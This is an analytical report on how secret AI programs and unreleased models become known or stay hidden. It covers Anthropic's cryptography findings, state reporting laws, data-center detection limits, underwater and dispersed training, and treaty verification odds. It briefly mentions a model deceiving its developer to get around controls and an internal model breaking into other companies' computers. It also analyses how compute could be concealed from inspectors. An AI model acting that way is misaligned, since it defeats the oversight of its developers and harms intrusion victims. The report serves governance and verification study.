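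Some people outside Anthropic had access to its unreleased model and could judge its abilities directly. Everyone else knew of one impressive result but not the model's name, so they can't check whether Anthropic has since released it or how far ahead of the public models it was.

The proof alone is weak evidence of a large lead. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, wrote that open problems were "dropping like flies". If a public model could have found the same proof with the same compute, the result would show no gap. Researchers could have tested this by giving the problem to public models, but the test became less useful once the proof was online, because a model could then look it up or train on it.

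### The lattice papers

Several new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers are based on lattice cryptography. Anthropic's model found a new quantum attack on some kinds of lattice problem. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards, so it is a theoretical advance and not a practical threat. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had used unreleased Claude models.

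Rumors circulated before the papers came out. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees, researchers who said they had seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) is an AI-written summary of remarks by Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Drake said Anthropic had planned to publish on November 25, then on November 27, and that the review circle was too large and used ordinary workplace chat. He thought the leaks were inadvertent.

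If the circle had 20 people, they had kept the secret for less than one person-year in total when Anthropic published. Under the simple model of leaks, there would be an even chance of a leak in that time only if each person had about a 60 percent chance of leaking in a year, which is 60 times the highest rate in the earlier table. One case cannot establish a rate, and Drake's account may be incomplete. But academics reviewing a paper that will soon be public have much less reason to keep quiet than employees of a covert program, so leaks from reviewers are a poor guide to how well such a program could keep secrets.

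Drake also said that Anthropic had given reviewers about 26 results, while the public release consisted of four papers. One paper can contain many results, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic withheld 22 results.

### The weaknesses that nobody would describe

The fourth case is harder to classify, because the government announced that a discovery existed but refused to say what it was. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces it to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking service, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The government asked them to pause. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites anonymous sources who said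 that all three had done so, Anthropic in October and Google in November, but VandeHei was not sure that all of them had.

The first public sign came on November 30, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The instruction suggests that OpenAI thought its models might be capable of such work, since a company would have little reason to forbid it otherwise. It could also have been a precaution, taken before anyone had found anything.

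Two days later the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The agencies named no systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it was at first unclear whether they meant Anthropic's lattice papers, published that Monday. British officials confirmed a separate, undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. For a day or so, outsiders could plausibly have mistaken the published results for the secret ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this.

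*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses outsiders soon made about the rest. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the two main kinds of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. VandeHei's sources said the companies had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. These accounts are compatible, because cryptographers call a system broken once an attack requires much less computation than its designers intended, even if nobody yet has enough computing power to run it.

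NSA guidance told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods. From this, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods was approved for those networks anyway. The NSA might have published the same list without any discovery, so the list's diagnostic value could be close to 1. The guidance also allowed larger RSA keys as a stopgap. That is slightly better evidence that those keys are still safe, because the NSA would take a serious risk by letting its own side protect secrets with a method it knew to be weak.

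The discovery's existence became public because the government wanted people to act on it. Owners of websites, banks and military networks will not replace their encryption early unless someone gives them a reason. The companies and the government still withheld the methods and the dates of discovery. A state that wanted to use such a weakness for spying would have no reason to warn anyone, so this case probably understates how long a covert program could keep a similar finding secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer.

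A state that secretly knew how to break a widely used form of encryption might reveal this by replacing it on its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to new encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. But a hurried switch would be weak evidence of a discovery, because organizations were already replacing the same encryption for fear of quantum computers. In June, for example, President Trump ordered US agencies to switch, with deadlines starting in 2030.

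### How internal models become known

Company announcements reveal the most, but companies choose what to announce and when, and competition can affect that choice. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of efficient calculation, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs established different bounds. OpenAI therefore probably did not just copy Anthropic's. It may have had an unpublished proof ready, or its model may have found one within hours of learning that the problem could be solved. If the proof was ready, Anthropic's announcement would have prompted OpenAI to release a result it was keeping to itself.

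Outside testers and early customers learn about a model before the public does, but they usually need the developer's permission to talk about it. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the cryptographic weaknesses are sworn to secrecy, and that those who speak out risk losing access to further information. The government also tests models, and VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. An official who has seen a model can warn other officials privately, so a government may have warning of a company's internal model when the public and other governments do not.

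Staff can reveal a model against their employer's wishes, as happened in part with the leaked OpenAI instruction. A model's own actions can also reveal it. If an internal model breaks into another company's computers, the victim will have records of the intrusion and may publish them, though the records might not show that an AI was responsible, or which one. A developer can reduce this risk by cutting the model off from the internet, but that makes the model less useful for some work.

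### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

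The summaries go to state officials confidentially, so the public does not see them. The law requires a public report on a specific model only when the developer deploys it. Deploying means making the model available to someone else, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report. A trial by a selected customer counts as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

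SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that finds a flaw in the world's encryption at its developer's request, without harming anyone, fits none of these definitions. The law also protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, which may reveal some information that the reporting rules miss.

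New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor could check a company's account of its internal models against the company's records, but officials reading a summary cannot.

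The revenue threshold exempts some well-funded developers from parts of the law. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. If it trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would have to report critical incidents, but with no revenue it would not have to publish a framework or send the state its assessments of internal use. A secret developer could also break the law, since officials cannot easily check a company's reports if they do not know it is training such a model.

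None of these laws binds a program run by a foreign government or by a company with no business in the three states. They also have little power over the US federal government. California's law places duties on companies and other nongovernmental groups, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. No state could force a federal agency to report classified work, because the US Constitution puts federal operations beyond the states' control.

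The NSA is considering whether to require that researchers doing sensitive AI work on code-breaking hold security clearances and let it see significant findings first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Under such rules, the government would learn more about internal models and the public would learn less.

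### Why public benchmarks lag behind

Public rankings mostly cover released models, so Raschka's 93 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a gap between release dates. The gap between the dates when the developers finished the models is:

true gap = public gap + leader's time before release − follower's time before release

Suppose Anthropic had its model for 60 days before release and Moonshot had its own for 20 (these figures are invented). The true gap would be the public gap of 93 days, plus 60, minus 20, or 133 days. If the two companies had waited equally long, the public gap would be accurate, even though both had been using better models than the public knew about.

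Benchmarks also consist mainly of questions with known answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles open questions, such as those behind the topology and cryptography findings. A published proof can therefore be better evidence of an internal model's abilities than a benchmark score, although the company chooses which results to publish.

### Would commercial pressure force a release?

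A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it before rivals catch up, and the known release delays of 2026 lasted weeks or months. So an analyst could reasonably expect a commercial developer's internal models to reach the public fairly soon, at least in some form.

A company can earn money from a model without releasing it to everyone. PSI had access to Anthropic's model before it was public. A developer can also use a model for its own research, which may be worth more than early sales if the work speeds up the next model. It may also release a weaker version and keep the strongest one, so a release does not prove that the company has nothing better.

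Governments can also delay a release. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has kept this scrutiny largely secret. He does not name the models or his sources, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delays were or whether the companies objected. If he is right, some companies had finished models they wanted to release but could not.

Commercial pressure does even less to reveal dangerous findings. Anthropic and OpenAI can sell access to a model that is good at mathematics, but they have said they will restrict its use against common encryption. According to the Reuters story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when. A state program has no customers and could use its best model for years without selling access to anyone.

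## Why a visible data center does not reveal its purpose

An internal-only model may leave no public trace, but the data center that runs it is usually visible. Outsiders who find the building still have to work out what it is for, because the same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data center whether its owner uses it to experiment on, train or deploy models. Scher and Thiergart point out that large training runs and other AI jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic, so even someone with access to the chips would find it hard to tell them apart.

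To hide a data center, an owner has to disguise its construction, power use and chip deliveries, but an owner who only wants to hide its purpose can leave all of that in the open and give a believable explanation for it. Parshall describes the inspector's task with two terms from arms control. Completeness means accounting for every chip, and correctness means checking that the known chips do what their owner declared. Satellite images and utility records help mostly with completeness.

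### What outsiders can infer about use

The cooling and power equipment outside a building can show that it is a data center, and roughly how much electricity its computers can use. It is less certain whether those computers run AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model that picks out likely AI sites from public information about power, rack density, cooling and size. Few owners disclose AI work, so the researchers could not assume that sites with no disclosed AI work did none. They used the model to narrow the search, not to classify sites definitively, and its score does not measure how much of a site's electricity goes to AI.

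Network layout would reveal more. The chips in a conventional large training run need fast links to exchange results, but a model that serves customers can run on a small group of chips that has little contact with the rest. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips with only slow connections between them. Inspectors could then check the cables, without reading any code, and be fairly sure that the chips were not working together on a large training run. Newer training methods that need less communication would weaken that conclusion. Fast links would show only that such a run is possible.

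The cables of a data center's internal network are indoors, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on that network. Traffic to the outside is modest and irregular. An internet provider might notice that a huge site exchanged almost no data with the public, which would be evidence that the site was not running a popular chatbot. But the provider could not tell from this whether the site was used for a secret training run or a company's private research.

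Location is weaker evidence. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) notes that serving sites are commonly in cities, close to users, where power is limited. A gigawatt campus in farmland may therefore be more likely to be for training, but jobs that nobody is waiting for can run almost anywhere. *From Barrier to Bridge* also describes a possible future in which serving stays on the training campuses, close to large shared datasets.

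Contracts and company announcements can establish who uses a site. Epoch AI names the owner of the chips at 86 of the 96 sites it covers and the users at 71, and labels each name confident, likely or speculative. It estimates the power and compute of each building at Google's Omaha site, but labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user there speculative. Even a confirmed user doesn't reveal a site's purpose, because a developer like Anthropic both trains models and serves them to customers.

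### Switching from serving to training

Some changes of use are easy to see. According to GlobeSt (2026), Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio opened as a conventional data center in 2017, switched to frontier AI in early 2025, and was due to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. The expansion may be running late, because Prometheus is not on Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 473 megawatts of IT power. Even a smaller expansion would need new cooling equipment and substations that satellites could photograph.

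An owner who switches existing AI chips from serving users to training models needs no new equipment. The change is mostly in software, so the building looks the same from above. Customers might notice slower service, but the owner could move them to another site. Knowing the type of chip may not help either. Scher and Thiergart note that engineers could probably adapt some serving chips for training without much effort.

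The utility might see the load become steadier, but better evidence requires much closer access. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a current probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, but only someone inside the building could attach the probe. Training also overlaps with serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which is largely the same work.

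### A commercial site with an unnamed tenant

Three men offered a family doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his farm, 35 times what he had paid for it in 1988. They would not name the buyer unless he signed a nondisclosure agreement. Quartz (2026) retells the story from NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) and calls such secrecy standard practice. Developers also buy land through shell companies, which keep the real buyer's name out of public filings.

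Local officials often sign these agreements too. Wisconsin Watch found that officials in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, kept Meta's $1 billion project hidden for more than a year. Officials had signed agreements for four of the state's seven major projects, and the other three also involved secrecy. Public Citizen, a campaign group, says Memphis residents learned about xAI's data center only weeks before it began operating.

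The industry has ordinary reasons for all this. A representative of the Data Center Coalition told Spotlight PA (2026) that news of a company's interest in a site can affect land prices and help competitors. Developers also want to protect potential tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

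Because these agreements are so common, they are poor evidence of a secret AI program. Researchers in Virginia found them in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Even if every secret program used one, the diagnostic value would be at most:

1 ÷ (25 ÷ 31) = 1.24

An analyst who began with a 5 percent suspicion would end at about 6 percent after finding such an agreement. The increase could be larger if fewer ordinary projects used them. Microsoft has pledged to stop using them with local governments, Pennsylvania's governor has banned them for data center projects at agencies he oversees, and lawmakers in several states have proposed wider bans. If only one ordinary project in ten used an agreement, finding one could multiply the odds of a secret program by up to 10. But the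 owner of a secret program would then have a reason to avoid them.

Reporters can sometimes identify who is behind a shell company. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* concluded that a Delaware company was apparently a front for Meta. Even if that is right, it identifies only the developer. A cloud company can openly run a data center while keeping its tenant's identity secret, and the tenant does not have to tell the cloud company what its models are for.

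### A classified project in a civilian data center

A government could also reserve part of a civilian data center for classified work. Nobody seems to have publicly documented a state doing this for a covert frontier program, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that controls its data centers might make training hard to distinguish from serving.

Suppose a civilian site has 100 megawatts of IT power and the government takes a fifth of its chips. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the site might average 70 megawatts, with those chips drawing 14 of that. If the classified project ran them at full power day and night, they would draw 20 megawatts, and the site's average would rise to 76. A busy month for ordinary customers could cause the same 9 percent increase. Yet 20 megawatts can run about 20,000 H100s, enough by Parshall's estimate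 for a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years.

The displaced customers might be easier to notice than the change in power use. They would have to wait for chips or rent them elsewhere, though in a growing market this could look like an ordinary shortage. Some of the site's staff would also know that part of the building was closed to them.

Under a treaty, a government might declare a data center but not all of its chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers several ways to hide chips, including putting them in secret rooms or among the declared ones. Parshall suggests that comparing the site's total power use with that of its declared equipment could limit the number of undeclared chips there. The comparison would not help if the government declared every chip but misdescribed the work they were doing.

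### The military complex near Beijing

On January 30, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. El Cronista's Spanish version of the report describes satellite images of deep holes at a site of about 1,500 acres, where construction had begun in mid-2024. US officials believed the complex would be a wartime command center with bunkers for China's military leaders. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, said the images suggested "several possible underground facilities," according to Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025).

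Signs at the site warned against drones and photography, according to Global Construction Review, and guards refused to discuss the project. A local shopkeeper called it a military area. The *Financial Times* found none of the references to the site on the Chinese internet that it would expect for a commercial project. But the site's purpose remained uncertain. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* quotes Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, who began his assessment with "if confirmed." Some experts doubted that the area suited underground bunkers. El Cronista's version of the report does not mention AI computing.

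That idea appears in Webster's commentary *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but was giving his personal opinion. He argues that a command center would justify heavy security, that the site has plenty of room, and that a nearby lake could cool a data center and partly mask its heat. He thinks the complex probably is a command center but may have a second use. He acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there.

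Webster's argument shows that the site could be suitable for a data center, but not that it contains one. A command center would need guards and deep foundations with or without AI chips, so neither is much evidence of a data center. The acreage is not informative either, because a data center can occupy a small part of its site. Meta's Beaver Dam complex, at 12 football fields, covers only about 3 percent of its 520 acres. Webster adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. Concealment could explain why nobody has found any, but it is no reason to think the program exists.

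Electricity would be a better test, because a lake can absorb a large AI site's heat but cannot supply the hundreds of megawatts the site would use. Analysts could look for a power plant, or for high-voltage lines and a large substation. A command center needs power too, though presumably much less. A modest power supply would therefore be good evidence against a large data center, even if much of the site were underground.

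### Missed programs and false alarms

Analysts who cannot determine a site's purpose may miss a real program because the site has a plausible commercial explanation, such as a known cloud company serving real customers from most of the building. They may also mistake an innocent site for a threat because its owner is secretive and its load is steady. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but makes analysts more likely to miss real programs.

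Suppose there are 1,300 candidate sites, close to the top of Pilz and Heim's 2023 range for data centers above 10 megawatts, and one of them houses a secret program. Analysts have a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites:

1,299 × 0.01 = about 13 false alarms

If the test always catches the real program, analysts will have a list of about 14 sites, and any one of them will have only a 7 percent chance of being the right one. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

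| False-alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 13 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 43% |

The number of candidates may be higher. *Who's Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026) reports that one project tracks more than 2,100 data centers in the United States alone, including proposed ones. Repeating the search can also add false alarms. If the errors were independent each time, four searches of the 1,300 sites would flag about 51 innocent ones at least once.

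A second, independent test would shorten the list but could remove the real program from it. Suppose the first test detects the program 80 percent of the time, and the second detects it half the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. If analysts act only when both tests flag a site, they can expect just 0.13 false alarms but will miss the program 60 percent of the time.

How many false alarms a government can accept depends on what it plans to do about them. Thirteen are manageable if the next step is to buy better images or look for a source inside, but too many if the next step is sabotage. An innocent owner may also struggle to prove that a suspicion is wrong. The most convincing methods that Scher and Thiergart describe let inspectors read the code or rerun some of the site's work in a data center that both sides trust. Either could expose trade secrets, so an owner with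 nothing else to hide might still refuse.

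## How large a program could stay hidden

Two published analyses estimate how large a secret program could be. One estimates the size of the smallest facility that outsiders can reliably find, and the other estimates the share of the world's compute that China could keep out of a treaty with the United States. Their results are hard to compare directly because a state could spread its hidden chips over many buildings.

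### Detection limits by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities of four sizes, each a tenth as large as the one before. The power figures assume H100-generation chips.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Owner not hiding the site | Owner hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
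| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive signature | No distinctive signature |

Detection gets much harder as a program shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents because the cooling equipment changes. At 10,000, a small building with an array of cooling towers looks odd, but at 1,000 the equipment is a central chiller, and buildings with central chillers contain 19 percent of US commercial floorspace. At 100 H100-equivalents, the outdoor units are a type found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

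Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 1 megawatt, and so do many hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A 100-kilowatt load is in the range of mid-size commercial customers, and the United States has millions of them. Small facilities also employ fewer people and produce fewer documents, so human sources and public records are less likely to reveal them.

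Other sensors can detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building but can't be used to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them. Their upper bound for a hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number they expect to remain untraced. The largest hidden cluster is likely to be much smaller, because the untraced chips probably belong to many different owners. But a cluster could also exceed the bound, which doesn't count chips that a state takes from a company whose purchases are on record.

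The 10,000 figure comes from one study, Clymer's satellite classifier. It shows that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites would escape detection. The effect of deliberate concealment is even less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the questions that need more research.

These limits also depend on the chip generation, because outsiders detect sites by their power use and heat. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's newest Omaha building in 2028, 10 megawatts would power about 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. If outsiders can still find only sites above 10 megawatts by then, an owner with the latest chips could hide five times as much compute in one building.

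### What a site of each size could train

The strict limits on training in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Parshall's estimate for the highest limit, 20,000 H100s for two years, comes to 40,000 chip-years. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time that each site would need to reach a limit:

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
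|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

The times are rough because they assume that every run uses its chips as efficiently as Parshall's. A treaty with the highest limit could still rely partly on satellites, because a violator in a hurry would need a site large enough to find. But a cluster in a shipping container could break the lowest limit in five months.

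That lowest limit comes from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and the smallest site that satellites reliably detect is 625 times as large. Such a treaty would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory and watching them in approved buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both measures to work better than searching as the limits fall, because inspectors would follow each chip. If every new chip stayed under monitoring, inspectors would only have to find those hidden before the treaty began.

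### Underwater and underground sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates a commercial cluster off Hainan. But Microsoft's capsule drew only 240 kilowatts, while a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much, spread over some 75 to 100 capsules.

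A submarine cable could supply that much power, and the sea would provide the cooling. Repairs would be a much bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. Microsoft's underwater servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, but the ones that did fail stayed out of use until the capsule came up. A state could install plenty of spare equipment and accept long delays.

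Once such a cluster was running, outsiders would have trouble finding it. The sea would usually disperse the heat before a thermal satellite could detect it. The transformers would hum, but transformers on ships and wind farms hum too, and a listening device would probably have to be inside the state's territorial waters to pick up the sound.

The construction would be easier to notice. Only 20 to 30 ships can lay the required power cables, and perhaps 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose pressure hulls are similar to those the plan would need. Satellites can watch the ships and shipyards, and ships would probably have to return for maintenance. Teague and colleagues conclude that the plan is possible for a rich state but makes sense only if concealment matters more than cost or speed.

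They think a state would more likely build underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. Once running, either might be easier for outsiders to find than an underwater cluster, but its construction would attract less attention. Industrial buildings seem the easiest option, because deliveries and staff coming and going would look normal.

Teague and colleagues discuss these alternatives only briefly, so the ranking is a judgment rather than the result of a detailed comparison. An underground site also has drawbacks. Satellites can photograph the digging, as they did at the military complex near Beijing, and the site needs electricity and a way to get rid of heat. Seismic sensors can sometimes pick up the vibration of fans and compressors below ground, but investigators need a suspected location first.

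### Dispersed training

A program could also divide a training run among many small sites, if the chips could work without the very fast links that conventional training needs. Researchers have been reducing that need. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind method called Streaming DiLoCo, in which chips exchange low-precision numbers while they keep computing. In tests on models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, it scored about as well as ordinary training.

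Those models are small. The largest had an eighth as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter copy of DeepSeek's R1, and that copy is far from the frontier. Clark reports that the benefits grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train larger ones this way. But the tests don't show that hundreds of scattered sites could train a frontier model without losing much time. The program would also have to install, repair and guard equipment at every site, and more people would know about it.

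Splitting a program up makes each site harder to find but gives outsiders more sites to find. If a program has k sites and outsiders have the same independent chance, d, of finding each one, then:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Suppose outsiders would have a 50 percent chance of finding a single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner splits the hardware among 100 sites and the chance of finding each is 1 percent, outsiders have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, so the owner is worse off. If the chance per site is 0.1 percent, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10 percent. In this example, splitting the hardware helps the owner only if the chance per site is below about 0.7 percent.

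Outsiders who discovered one small site might also learn very little. They would have found 1 percent of the program's compute, and they might mistake the site for the whole program or for an ordinary company's server room.

### Combining weak detection channels

Intelligence agencies rarely depend on one kind of evidence. Suppose satellites, chip records and human sources each have a 50 percent chance of missing a program. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

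0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

So three mediocre channels together would miss only one program in eight. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses this logic to argue that an inspection system can work without being perfect. A state that wants its cheating to stay secret has to get past every channel every time, and one failure can expose it. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

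With a one-in-eight chance of being missed, the cost of being caught would have to be only about 1.14 times the expected gain.

The real chance of a miss is probably higher than one in eight, because the channels share blind spots. A smaller site needs less cooling and draws less power, so it is harder to detect in both satellite images and power records. More efficient chips have the same effect. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these two channels as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity, but this is true only of some buildings. A host state may also control the utility records, the permits and the people investigators would like to interview.

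Suppose half of all secret programs have careful owners and half have careless ones. Each channel misses a careful owner's program 80 percent of the time and a careless owner's 20 percent of the time. On average, each channel still misses half of the programs. The chance that all three miss is now:

(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.26

That is about one program in four, twice as many as before. Almost all of the programs that escape belong to careful owners, so a fourth channel with the same weakness would lower the share missed only to about 21 percent, compared with 6 percent if all four channels were independent. In the worst case, where all the channels miss exactly the same programs, half of the programs would escape no matter how many channels were added.

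A new channel is therefore most useful if it can detect what the others miss. For example, an insider may know about an underground site that no satellite can see, but an owner who is careful to hide buildings is probably careful about staff too.

In this example, deterrence weakens less than detection. With a 26 percent chance of a miss, the penalty for being caught would have to be 1.35 times the gain from cheating to deter a state, instead of 1.14 times. Even if half of all programs escaped detection, a penalty of twice the gain would be enough, if the cheating state judged the odds correctly and other states imposed the penalty.

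More channels also produce more false alarms if investigators follow up every lead, just as repeated searches do.

### The AI 2040 estimate

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. In its main scenario, Plan A, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not expect governments to follow it. The consequences described in the scenario are the project's predictions of what would happen if governments did.

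The deal would put inspectors in both countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the main steps. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate existing chips, mostly by finding the largest data centers and tracing the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them to approved data centers that both sides could audit.

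A supplement called *Covert AI Projects* estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, though the United States might still have strong suspicions. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins an equally competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal.

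The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the 20.2 million sold through 2025. On that base, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A reader gave the supplement's median as 1.5 million, and one author replied that this was before accounting for detection. The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project uses about 500,000.

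| | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Project in the scenario's covert branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median, before accounting for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

The percentages refer to the world's compute when the deal begins. If the deal began in late 2029, with many more chips installed, the same 1.5 million would be a smaller share. Astral Codex Ten gives a single figure of 1.5 percent for the compute that might stay hidden, slightly above the top of the range and twice the median's share.

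The authors think outsiders would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, even with existing methods, though they are not sure. By 2040 in the scenario, the governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and can check what chips are doing without seeing private data. The simple model of leaks gives some support for eventual detection. If 200 people knew about a project and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it each year, the secret would have only about a 14 percent chance of lasting ten years.

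### What 500,000 H100-equivalents could do

The project in the scenario would be very large by today's standards, with about 45 percent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2. At Parshall's rate, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. It could also run existing models on a large scale, for example to look for weaknesses in other countries' software.

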